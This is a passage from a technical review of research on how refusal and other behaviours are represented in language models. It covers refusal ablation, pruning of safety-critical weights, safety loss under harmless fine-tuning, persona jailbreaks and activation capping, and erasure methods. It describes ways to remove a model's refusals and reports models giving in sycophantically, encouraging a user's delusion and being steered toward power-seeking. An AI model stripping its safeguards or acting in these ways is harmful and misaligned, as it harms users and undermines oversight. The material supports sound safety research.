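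In Llama, a predictive model trained on all the measures except activation strength could pick out features with fewer side effects. Relative to the size of their effect on the output, features it predicted to be clean disturbed 26% fewer later features than those it predicted to be messy. The reduction was 4% in Gemma, and Pythia showed no clear difference. In GPT-2, a predictive model that used only geometric measures gave a 13% reduction. A dictionary four times larger gave similar predictions in Llama but made the selection less reliable.

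Duan's results support the idea that crowded directions are riskier to edit, at least in GPT-2, but no single measure worked best everywhere. The results are also counts of feature changes, many of which may be harmless. A direction that disturbs fifty features for rare topics could do less harm than one that disturbs a single feature for negation.

### The refusal feature and the philosophy feature

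An earlier experiment shows why tests of refusal need a comparison with an unrelated feature. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) held a refusal feature at a fixed high value in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini to make it refuse more harmful requests. They edited the sixth of its 32 layers, so this is one of the few benchmark tests of an early-layer edit. They also made a similar edit in Llama 3.1 8B.

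| Model and edit | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, unedited | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini, moderate strength | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini, higher strength | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steered | 59.1% | 64.6% | 60.7% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the model refusing a benchmark question, so refusals didn't cause these losses. Scores fell in every category of MMLU, including mathematics, and the edited Phi-3 Mini chose answer C far more often than the other options.

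The drop in scores from amplifying refusal may not mean that refusal shares features with knowledge and reasoning. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy in the same way, some benchmark scores fell even further. Philosophy appeared in unrelated answers, and one reply named the computer scientist Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They concluded that the losses come from this kind of steering in general, not from a particular conflict between safety and ability.

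The comparison is limited because it involves only one unrelated feature and the two edits may not have been equally large relative to the activations. We can also infer little from it about removing a feature, because holding a feature high on every token creates activations that rarely occur in ordinary text, whereas removing one changes little on texts where it is inactive.

### Changed decisions after refusal removal

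Benchmarks can miss changes in how a model makes judgements. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes by comparing Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with versions whose weights a third party had edited to remove refusal ("abliteration"). Each model played the research director of a fund. All four received the same analysts' briefs and debate transcript, then predicted whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the next week, stated their confidence and wrote one sentence arguing against their own decision. Each model made five attempts at each decision for 60 shares over 18 weeks, giving 21,600 decisions in total.

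The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Weekly share price movements are also nearly unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two versions of a model reflects inclination more than skill.

| Measure | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
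| Words of uncertainty, per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |
| Average stated confidence, on a scale of 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |

Both edited models were more optimistic, wrote longer self-criticisms, and used fewer words of doubt and more concessions. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and clearly rose in Qwen. The rising market doesn't explain the optimism, because both versions of each model saw the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The edited models hadn't simply become worse at following instructions either. Qwen met the formatting requirements equally well before and after the edit, and Gemma showed only small declines, such as naming a specific price or level less often when asked what would change its mind.

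Only the optimism effect confirmed a prediction Fafuła had registered in advance. A registered prediction about very low confidence failed because almost no decisions fell in that range. Fafuła finalized the list of doubt words only after collecting the data. The study used only one task, in Polish, with the models playing one role.

Fafuła had no version of either model with an unrelated direction removed, so the study can't separate the effect of removing refusal from the effect of editing the weights at all. Both edited models came from the same publisher, whose method is not fully public. Small technical differences can also be mistaken for an effect. In a first run, an outdated chat template in the edited Gemma garbled its prompts, and Fafuła discarded and repeated that run. A pilot study with mismatched compression also gave a different result for confidence.

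If overlap with the refusal direction causes these shifts, the refusal direction should overlap with the optimism or confidence direction by a different amount in each model, and the overlap with confidence should have opposite signs in different models. Fafuła proposes measuring this but has not done so. The study is evidence that edited models can behave differently on tasks unrelated to refusal, but not yet that overlap between directions explains the difference.

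### Inherent cost or imprecise direction

Researchers disagree about why removing refusal sometimes damages other abilities. Some think the damage is inherent, because refusal depends on features that the model also uses for reasoning and language. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026) argues instead that much of the damage comes from using an imprecise direction, which mixes refusal with unrelated features of language and reasoning.

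If the loss is inherent, every edit that removes the behaviour should do some damage, however well researchers choose the direction. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives some support for this. It ablated a refusal direction in four models that write out their reasoning before answering, and the models generally did worse on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. The study suggests that refusal and general ability are partly entangled. But it used a difference-in-means direction computed from the tokens of the models' reasoning, which could easily include features of reasoning itself, so the artefact view would predict the same result.

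*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), which used random directions as a comparison, found much less damage. It tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions. Ablating the refusal direction changed scores by −2.1 to +0.7 points, compared with −0.6 to +0.5 for a random direction. The only sizeable drop was in Qwen3 32B, which fell from 74.7% to 72.6% but scored 74.8% with a random direction ablated. This drop could be a small real effect or noise. The test required only a single-letter answer, so it would miss damage that builds up over a long chain of reasoning, which may be why the reasoning models looked worse.

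The most direct comparison is still by Wollschläger and colleagues, whose trained refusal directions lowered TruthfulQA performance about 40% less than difference-in-means directions did. That 40% of the drop was clearly avoidable. Some of the rest may be the intended change in behaviour, since TruthfulQA questions resemble ones that models refuse.

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), forcing the directions for five personality traits to be perpendicular made steering much less effective. The original directions for extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, and neuroticism had cosines of about −0.4 to −0.55 with the other four traits. Geometry partly explains the loss, because if two directions have a cosine of c, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other has only √(1 − c²) of its length, or 73% when c is 0.68.

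With smaller cosines, avoiding one other direction removes little of the behavioural direction's length, about 5% when the cosine c is 0.3. The loss grows with the number of directions to avoid. If k directions are at right angles to one another and each has a cosine of c with the behavioural direction, the fraction of its length that remains is √(1 − kc²). Ten such directions at 0.3 would leave only 32%. The loss therefore depends more on how many needed features overlap with the behaviour than on the largest single overlap, and none of these studies counted the overlapping features for refusal.

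Directions can also overlap because of the examples used to compute them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that making steering vectors perpendicular reduced interference between traits but did not eliminate it. Its directions for warmth and sycophancy remained hard to separate, and almost none of its training examples were warm without being sycophantic. Better examples might separate the two directions. But if warmth and sycophancy usually occur together in the text that models learn from, the model itself may represent them as related, and new examples would only partly separate them. Some overlap may also be useful to the model, as Kozlowski and colleagues' whitening test suggested.

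For standard benchmarks, the evidence favours the artefact view. Ablating refusal often does little damage, and a better direction reduces whatever damage there is. Some small amount of damage may still be unavoidable, especially to long reasoning and the kind of judgement Fafuła measured. To test this, researchers would need to compare increasingly precise directions that all change the behaviour equally, and see whether the damage falls to the level of a random direction or stops above it. None of these studies has made that comparison in any layer, including the early ones, where an imprecise direction is likely to contain the most information about vocabulary and sentence structure.

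## Whether safety training has its own part of the weights

Refusal may share weights with other abilities even if it has its own direction. Training on unrelated material could then accidentally weaken refusal. This is less likely if the effects of safety training are in separate weights.

### Why separate directions can share weights

Attention and MLP blocks each write to the residual stream through an output matrix W, which turns an input x into Wx. In Llama 2 7B, the output matrix of an attention block has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 17 million, which together determine every direction the block can write.

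Each training example changes the whole matrix slightly. If δ is the change in output that would make the desired reply more likely, a training step of size η adds:

ΔW = η δxᵀ

For any other input x′, the output then changes by η(x·x′)δ. Suppose a harmful request gives the input x = (0.8, 0.6), and training strengthens the refusal direction r, so that δ = r. An ordinary request with the input x′ = (1, 0) has x·x′ = 0.8, so the same step pushes it toward refusal 80% as strongly as it pushes the harmful one. This is true whatever the angle between r and the directions for grammar or arithmetic. Other training examples have to correct the error by changing the same matrix again.

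### Comparing two training updates

Researchers can find where training changed a matrix most by subtracting the old weights from the new ones and applying singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input pattern v and writes one output direction u, with strength σ. The output directions are at right angles to one another. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the first few output directions span a subspace that contains the largest changes.

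Suppose one update has k main output directions u_i and another has m main output directions w_j. The overlap of their subspaces is:

overlap = Σ (u_i·w_j)² / min(k, m), summed over all pairs

It is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. For example, in four dimensions, let the first update have u₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), and the second have w₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0). The squared dot products add up to 1 + 0.36, so the overlap is 1.36/2 = 0.68. Two random planes in four dimensions have an average overlap of 0.5, so this is only 0.18 above chance. In general, the chance level is the larger of k and m divided by the number of dimensions. For two sets of 100 directions in 4,096 dimensions, it is only about 0.024.

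The measure does not account for the input patterns. If one update writes to u in response to harmful requests and another writes to u in response to maths problems, their overlap is 1, even though they may hardly affect each other.

### The safety-subspace study

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the alignment update, the difference between the base model and the chat version its developer released. They then fine-tuned the chat version on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful questions and answers, and compared the three updates.

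The harmful and alignment updates were not the pair that overlapped most in any layer of any model. They should have been if safety had its own subspace, because the harmful update undoes part of what alignment training did. In the main results, the harmful update overlapped most with the maths update. Both started from the same chat model, which could explain some of their similarity. But when Ponkshe and colleagues replaced the chat versions with base models trained only on safe replies, the maths and safety updates overlapped most, which is also not the pair we would expect if safety had its own subspace.

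They also tested what the alignment directions do by keeping only the part of each fine-tuning update that lay along a quarter of the possible directions, either the main alignment directions or random ones. The table gives the gain in GSM8K accuracy after maths training and the rise in harmfulness (scored from 1 to 5) after harmful training.

| Model | Maths: full update | Maths: alignment directions | Maths: random directions | Harm: full update | Harm: alignment directions | Harm: random directions |
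|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +23 points | +8 | +4 | +1.27 | +0.49 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +14 points | +6 | +3 | +0.54 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +11 points | +3 | +2 | +0.69 | +0.24 | +0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | +10 points | +4 | +3 | +1.67 | +0.60 | +0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +7 points | 0 | +1 | +0.82 | +0.26 | +0.10 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions make any training more effective, whether useful or harmful. The results for the two smallest models fit this well, since the alignment directions roughly doubled the gains in both maths and harmfulness. In the three larger models, they multiplied the gain in harmfulness by at least 2.6 but changed the maths gain by only one point, which could be noise. The alignment directions may therefore be more specific to safety in larger models than Ponkshe and colleagues conclude, although the maths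 gains there were too small for a firm comparison.

In another test, the training data was 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. Removing the part of the update that lay along the alignment directions reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy, so it did not selectively filter out the harmful part. Repeating the projections in ten layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B gave no clean separation in any of them, early or late.

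These results are consistent with the success of steering and ablation. Ponkshe and colleagues point out that a direction can control refusal at one layer of a fixed model without belonging to a stable subspace used only for safety.

### The pruning study

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat contributed to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to answering ordinary instructions. They then set to zero the weights that mattered for refusal but not for ordinary answers.

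Removing less than 3% of the weights raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six benchmarks stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 before the edit. Guessing would score about 0.38, so a model at 0.50 would have lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. Another edit removed at most 2.5% of the matrices' output directions, instead of single weights, and preserved accuracy better. In one case, the model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests while its accuracy stayed at 0.58. Wei and colleagues detected refusals by looking for set phrases, so incoherent replies would have counted as failures to refuse.

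When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusal without sparing those needed for ordinary answers, the 7B model's accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important output direction for safety lowered it to 0.38. They suggest that such edits damage the model's ability to write grammatical text. The weights that contribute most to refusal therefore seem to be needed for ordinary language too. The two groups of weights overlapped more in attention blocks than in MLP blocks.

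Freezing the safety-critical weights did not preserve refusal either. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the 7B model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests. When about two-thirds of its weights were frozen, starting with those most important for safety, it still failed to refuse 89%. Fine-tuning can evidently weaken refusal by changing other weights.

### Whether the two studies conflict

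The studies mostly address different questions. Wei and colleagues asked whether refusal depends on some weights that ordinary answers can do without. Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether the main directions of a training update contain safety and little else. Refusal can need a small safety-specific part of the model and still rely mostly on parts shared with other abilities. Accuracy collapsed when Wei and colleagues left out the exclusion step, which supports this possibility.

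A small set of weights also doesn't have to lie in a small subspace. Wei and colleagues ranked the weights within each row of a matrix, where each row produces one coordinate of the output. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, 3% of each row is about 120 weights. Removing them can change every output coordinate, so a search for a few output directions could easily miss them.

The edit that removed output directions is harder to reconcile with the claim that no linear subspace isolates safety, because the subspace it removed isolated safety fairly well in Llama 2. But Wei and colleagues built that subspace from the model's outputs on harmful and ordinary prompts, and made it orthogonal to the directions used for ordinary answers. Ponkshe and colleagues took theirs from whole training updates, which also contain what the model learned about following instructions. Their results are good evidence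 that this method doesn't find a safety subspace, but Ponkshe and colleagues did not test the subspace that Wei and colleagues used.

More recent work supports the idea that some behaviours have separable weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that help a model write harmful answers, rather than those that help it refuse. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks that stopped the model from refusing. Most abilities changed little, although the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about finance. The same method, which excludes weights shared with other abilities, could not isolate factual knowledge, so excluding shared weights does not guarantee a clean separation.

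Orgad and colleagues stress that the weights they found are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers. A model that keeps only those weights stops working, because writing a harmful answer also takes general language ability. The separation was clearest in models with safety training. In a series of checkpoints from OLMo 3 7B, it extended beyond refusal only after the model began training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

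The result can also depend on how much training a study examines. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the gradient for a safe refusal has only a few main directions, which are nearly opposite to the gradients for harmful examples. This seems to contradict the subspace study, because the overlap measure ignores sign and would count opposite directions as fully overlapping. But a gradient describes a single training step, while an alignment update is the sum of many steps that also taught the model other things. The choice of coordinates may matter too. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety and general learning overlap in the original weights, and tries to separate them by rewriting the weights in a different form.

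### How training could drift into safety weights

Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as maths, often weakens refusal. This is unexpected if refusal depends on a small part of the weights, because a random change to billions of weights would have almost no component in any small subspace. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can start at right angles to the safety-relevant directions and still bend toward them.

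They measure safety loss by how far the model's replies to safety prompts move from the original ones. For a small change Δθ in the weights, this is approximately:

safety loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the replies respond to a change in the weights in each direction. The argument requires three conditions. A few directions must account for nearly all of this sensitivity, and the first training step must barely move the weights along them. The third condition, called curvature coupling, is that moving along the task's gradient creates a new gradient toward these sensitive directions.

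Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let a affect safety and b affect only the task, with both starting at zero, and let the training loss be L = −b + cab. At the start, the gradient for a is zero, so training increases only b. But the gradient for a is cb, which grows as b does. After a short time t:

b ≈ t

a ≈ −ct²/2

If the safety loss is ½λa², it grows with training time t as λc²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time quadruples the drift in a and multiplies the safety loss by sixteen. Removing the safety component from the first step would not reduce the drift, because that component is zero at the start.

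For a full model, with g as the initial gradient of the training loss and H as the matrix of its second derivatives, the change in the weights is:

Δθ = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + …

Curvature coupling means that Hg has a substantial component in the sensitive directions even though g does not. Springer and colleagues conclude that safety loss grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training.

The main proof assumes that the original model already gives exactly the ideal replies to safety prompts, though an appendix weakens this to a condition on how safety loss behaves near the starting point. It also assumes a smooth loss and training in infinitely small steps, whereas real training takes finite, noisy steps. Even under these assumptions, the proof does not fully establish the t⁴ law, because it leaves an error term proportional to t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The example avoids this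 problem only because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. Springer and colleagues' claim that the degradation is inevitable applies only where coupling exists.

### Testing the curvature argument

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the argument in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. A few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity to safety examples, as the argument requires. Some of this concentration was unavoidable, because they estimated F from 100 examples and so could find at most 100 sensitive directions.

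They also computed how far each finished update extended into the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this score was mostly higher for harmful data and bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary tasks. One exception was a set of ordinary instructions chosen because they tend to weaken safety. Training on this set raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, but the update's score was not clearly higher. The relationship was also unclear with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. A larger update in the same direction gets a higher score, so the score could partly reflect how much the model changed overall.

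None of these tests shows that training began at right angles to the sensitive directions and then curved toward them. Springer and colleagues did not measure the coupling because measuring it would have taken too much computation.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 100 harmless examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful training data. After training on them, Llama 3.1 8B answered 53% of harmful requests, up from 6% before training. After training on 100 random examples, it answered 76%. Avoiding an initial conflict therefore reduced the loss of refusals but did not prevent it. This indirectly supports the curvature argument, but the selected examples may still have had some gradient in the safety-relevant directions from the start.

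Guo and colleagues' measurements of curvature fit less well with Springer and colleagues' account. Safety training reduced the model's sensitivity by a factor of about 100 in most layers, so the safety-trained model was not in the sharply curved region that Springer and colleagues describe. After harmless fine-tuning, sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last MLP block but continued to fall in the middle layers. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the late step that turns recognition of harm into a refusal.

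The rise could also result from weaker refusal. Their measure uses the gradient of refusal replies, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse and grows as refusal becomes less likely. They also restored 97% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores by copying the last layer's activation from the safer model. This is weak evidence about where the damage began, because the model computes its next word directly from that activation, so copying it would restore most of the difference in any case.

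Longer training does not always make a model less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell, and the two 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they began. The t⁴ law covers only early training, so it could still describe the initial rise. The safety classifier also overstated the harm by flagging many meaningless one-letter replies as unsafe.

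## What overlap means for precise edits to behaviour

A developer may want to correct a single behaviour, such as excessive refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) or a persona that drifts during long conversations. Fine-tuning changes weights that many behaviours share. Editing activations leaves the weights alone but changes every feature that overlaps with the edited direction. Developers can limit the damage by editing only when an activation leaves its normal range, by protecting chosen directions, by making the smallest change that removes a property, or by choosing features for their effect on the output. Each method has drawbacks, and none helps if the developer has misjudged what the behaviour includes.

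### Sycophancy and changing one's mind

A model should keep a correct answer when a user merely objects, but change a wrong one when given evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers on average. When given a reference note, it corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones.

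Training Llama to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset cut the rate at which it gave in by 32.9 points, but it also cut the rate of justified corrections by about 50 points. Training for both resistance and justified correction reduced this conflict, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two abilities still did not improve together.

Ma and colleagues computed a direction for each behaviour from the average change in activations after the user's second message. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84. On one dataset, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of their 50 most important MLP neurons. Some of this overlap may come from the method, because both directions come from comparing conversations with and without a second user message, so they include the effect that any follow-up message has on activations. The training results don't depend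 on these directions, so the evidence for the conflict is stronger than the evidence for its cause.

### How the Assistant Axis was found

Persona drift is a more promising target, because a developer can describe the normal state and leave it unchanged. *The Assistant Axis* studied this drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another model, the researchers wrote 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and ghost, along with five system prompts per role and 240 questions. Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. A judge model sorted the replies by how fully the model played the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over the reply tokens, separately for replies that played the role fully and partly, producing 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

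Depending on the model, 4 to 19 principal components explained 70% of the variance among these vectors. The first component was similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and sea monsters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was at the same end as the evaluators, within 3% of the edge of the range, but its positions on the next nine components were unremarkable.

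The researchers defined the Assistant Axis at each layer as a difference of averages:

v = mean(default Assistant replies) − mean(vectors of fully played roles)

This difference had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of each model. The paper recommends using the difference rather than the component because the first component might represent something else in another model.

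The axis seems to predate chat training. The untuned version of Gemma had nearly identical components to the tuned version when it processed the same replies. Steering untuned models toward the Assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. The axis may therefore overlap with the model's general representation of helpful professionals, and an edit along it could affect how the model writes about them.

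In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. When a role prompt had moved the first reply away from the Assistant end, the model was more likely to answer a harmful question in the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

### Activation capping

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. Activation capping changes an activation only if its component along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

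h → h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v has length one. Suppose τ is 3. If the component v·h is 5, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If the component is 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the component to 3.

Capping had a useful effect only when applied to several neighbouring layers. The researchers tried different depths, widths and thresholds, and got the best results from layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Both ranges start about 70% of the way through the model, long after the early layers have joined word fragments. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of the components they had recorded across role-played and ordinary replies.

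The test of capping used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. Without capping, these drew harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Capping cut the number of harmful replies by nearly 60%, so a model that started at 80% would still give harmful replies about 32% of the time. Scores did not fall on benchmarks for instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some rose slightly.

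The researchers also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages. Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening an AI and dismissed their family's worries when it was uncapped, but answered more cautiously when capped. In another conversation, the capped model supported a lonely user and suggested contact with other people instead of presenting itself as their only companion.

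These results are the best evidence so far that an activation edit can correct a persona without a measurable loss of ability, but they probably overstate the edit's precision somewhat. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks on which they reported results, and they summed the benchmark changes, so a gain on one could offset a small loss on another. The threshold was also close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies, so if activations are spread evenly around that average, capping slightly changes about half of those replies. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant end, so capping might weaken creative writing, which none of the four benchmarks tested.

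A cap on activation suits persona drift because the extreme values are the problem. It doesn't suit excessive refusal, because a model may have the same activation along the refusal direction when it refuses a harmless question as when it rightly refuses a dangerous request. A cap would affect the justified refusals at least as much as the mistaken ones, so the developer needs to change which requests trigger refusal.

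### Protecting one direction at the expense of others

If a developer knows which feature an edit might damage, they can remove that feature's direction from the edit. This is called orthogonalising. Take the earlier example, with a behavioural direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a plural marker w = (1, 0, 0). Adding 5r raises the reading along r by 5, but also raises the plural reading by 3. To protect the plural marker, the developer subtracts the part of r that lies along it:

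r′ = r − (r·w)w = (0, 0.8, 0)

Adding 5r′ = (0, 4, 0) doesn't change the plural reading, but the reading along r rises by only 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, or 64% of the intended amount. In general, the edit keeps a fraction 1 − c² of its intended effect, where c is the cosine between the two directions. For the cosines that Ma and colleagues found, that fraction would be between 29% and 84%.

The developer can make up the loss with a stronger edit, (0, 6.25, 0), which again raises the reading along r by 5. Suppose the model also relies on a third feature, q = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which the developer didn't know to protect. The original edit, 5r = (3, 4, 0), changed the reading along q by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. The stronger edit changes it by 6.25 × 0.6 = 3.75, so protecting one feature has increased the damage to another by more than half.

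Ma and colleagues tried mutual protection in 36 steering settings on TruthfulQA. They called a setting selective if the model gave in to pressure no more often than before and corrected its errors more often. With protection, the number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 overall but fell from 2 to 1 in Llama 3.1 8B. The best result in Gemma came from the unprotected directions. With so many settings and only one multiple-choice dataset, some of these successes could be due to chance.

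When only a small part of an edit overlaps with basic language processing, removing that part to protect the processing weakens the edit only slightly. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) removed the part of a steering vector that redirects the model's attention between tokens. This part made up little of the vector's length, and the edit kept over 95% of its effect.

A behaviour that depends on several directions is harder to protect. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models toward or away from corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. This also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer when the models were steered toward each trait, averaged over the three traits and seven ways of presenting the requests.

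| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, usual refusal direction removed | Steered, learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the usual refusal direction from the steering vector helped only slightly. Li and Kasneci then trained a direction so that, with it removed, the steered model would be at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as the unsteered model. They added two constraints: steering should have the same effect on the chosen trait, and the model should not refuse more harmless requests. On average, the corrected vectors had between 88% and 113% of the original effect. In a test on Llama, dropping both constraints raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 50 points.

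This is good evidence that much of the safety loss was avoidable. But the two Qwen models became safer than they were without steering, so the correction must have done more than remove interference. Removing a direction r from a steering vector v changes its component along any other direction s by −(r·v)(r·s), which can be positive. The corrected vectors probably push toward refusal. That may be welcome, but it would mean that an edit intended to change self-awareness also changed refusal.

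Removing an overlap can also fail to separate two behaviours. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained Qwen3.5 9B on documents about invented characters with two traits each. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. After training, the model showed neither trait, but steering it toward the rubber-duck style made it discourage friendships in up to 70% of replies. Without the documents, steering never had this effect.

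Hahm and colleagues then removed the direction for discouraging friendships from the steering vector, but the model still discouraged them in up to 60% of replies. For the other two characters, the rate of the unwanted trait rose from 60% to 70% in one case and fell from 90% to 80% in the other. These are the highest rates across many layers and steering strengths, and with ten test questions per trait, a change of ten points is probably a single reply. Even so, removing the direction clearly did not eliminate the unwanted traits. The first trait can apparently lead the later layers to produce the second, even when the edit has no component along the second trait's direction. Training the model not to show the unwanted trait did prevent it from appearing after later fine-tuning, but only because the researchers already knew what to look for.

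### Least-change erasure

Directional ablation removes everything along a direction, including variation unrelated to the behaviour. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, derives the smallest edit that hides a labelled property from linear classifiers. If X is the activation, Z the label and r(X) the edited activation, the condition is:

Cov(r(X), Z) = 0

This is equivalent to requiring that the average activation be the same for every label. A linear classifier that uses the activation then can't achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores it, for any of the usual convex loss functions. LEACE is the affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that meets this condition with the smallest average squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖².

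For a property with two labels, let d be the difference between the two average activations, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix. If Σ has an inverse, the general formula reduces to:

r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Like directional ablation with a difference-in-means direction, this subtracts a multiple of d. But it chooses the multiple by measuring from the mean instead of from zero, and by giving less weight to coordinates that vary widely for other reasons.

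Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the mean is zero, and the first coordinate, which marks plurals, has a variance of 9, while the other two have a variance of 1. For the activation (1, 0, 0), directional ablation lowers the plural coordinate from 1 to 0.64. LEACE subtracts only 0.098d, which lowers it to 0.94. Over all activations, the average squared change is 3.88 with directional ablation and 1.47 with LEACE. Both edits make the two averages equal, but LEACE changes activations on ordinary text less.

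*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that directional ablation is equivalent to LEACE when activations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Real residual streams have a large shared mean and very unequal variances, so ablation usually changes activations more than it has to.

*LEACE* also proves that the same edit is the best one under any weighting of the squared change. A developer therefore doesn't have to decide which directions matter most. That choice does matter for steering, which has to move the activation a set distance toward a target. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage from moving h to x as:

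damage = (x − h)ᵀ M (x − h)

M is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text, so the damage measure gives more weight to changes along directions the model uses often or strongly. In Qwen2.5 14B, this measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. Stronger steering would lower accuracy and increase almost any measure of damage, so the correlation is weak evidence for this particular weighting. A rare but important feature contributes little to M, so large changes to it would add little to the measured damage.

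Erasure has limits as a way to correct behaviour. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover the property, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear. The edit also removes whatever else differs between the labelled groups. A variant, SPLINCE, addresses part of this by preserving the activations' covariance with a second label, such as one for a task the model must still perform. Estimating the covariance matrix reliably takes a lot of text, because it has more than eight million distinct entries in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Complete erasure is also rarely the goal, since a developer who wants fewer needless refusals still needs the model to recognise harmful requests.

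### Features that detect and features that act

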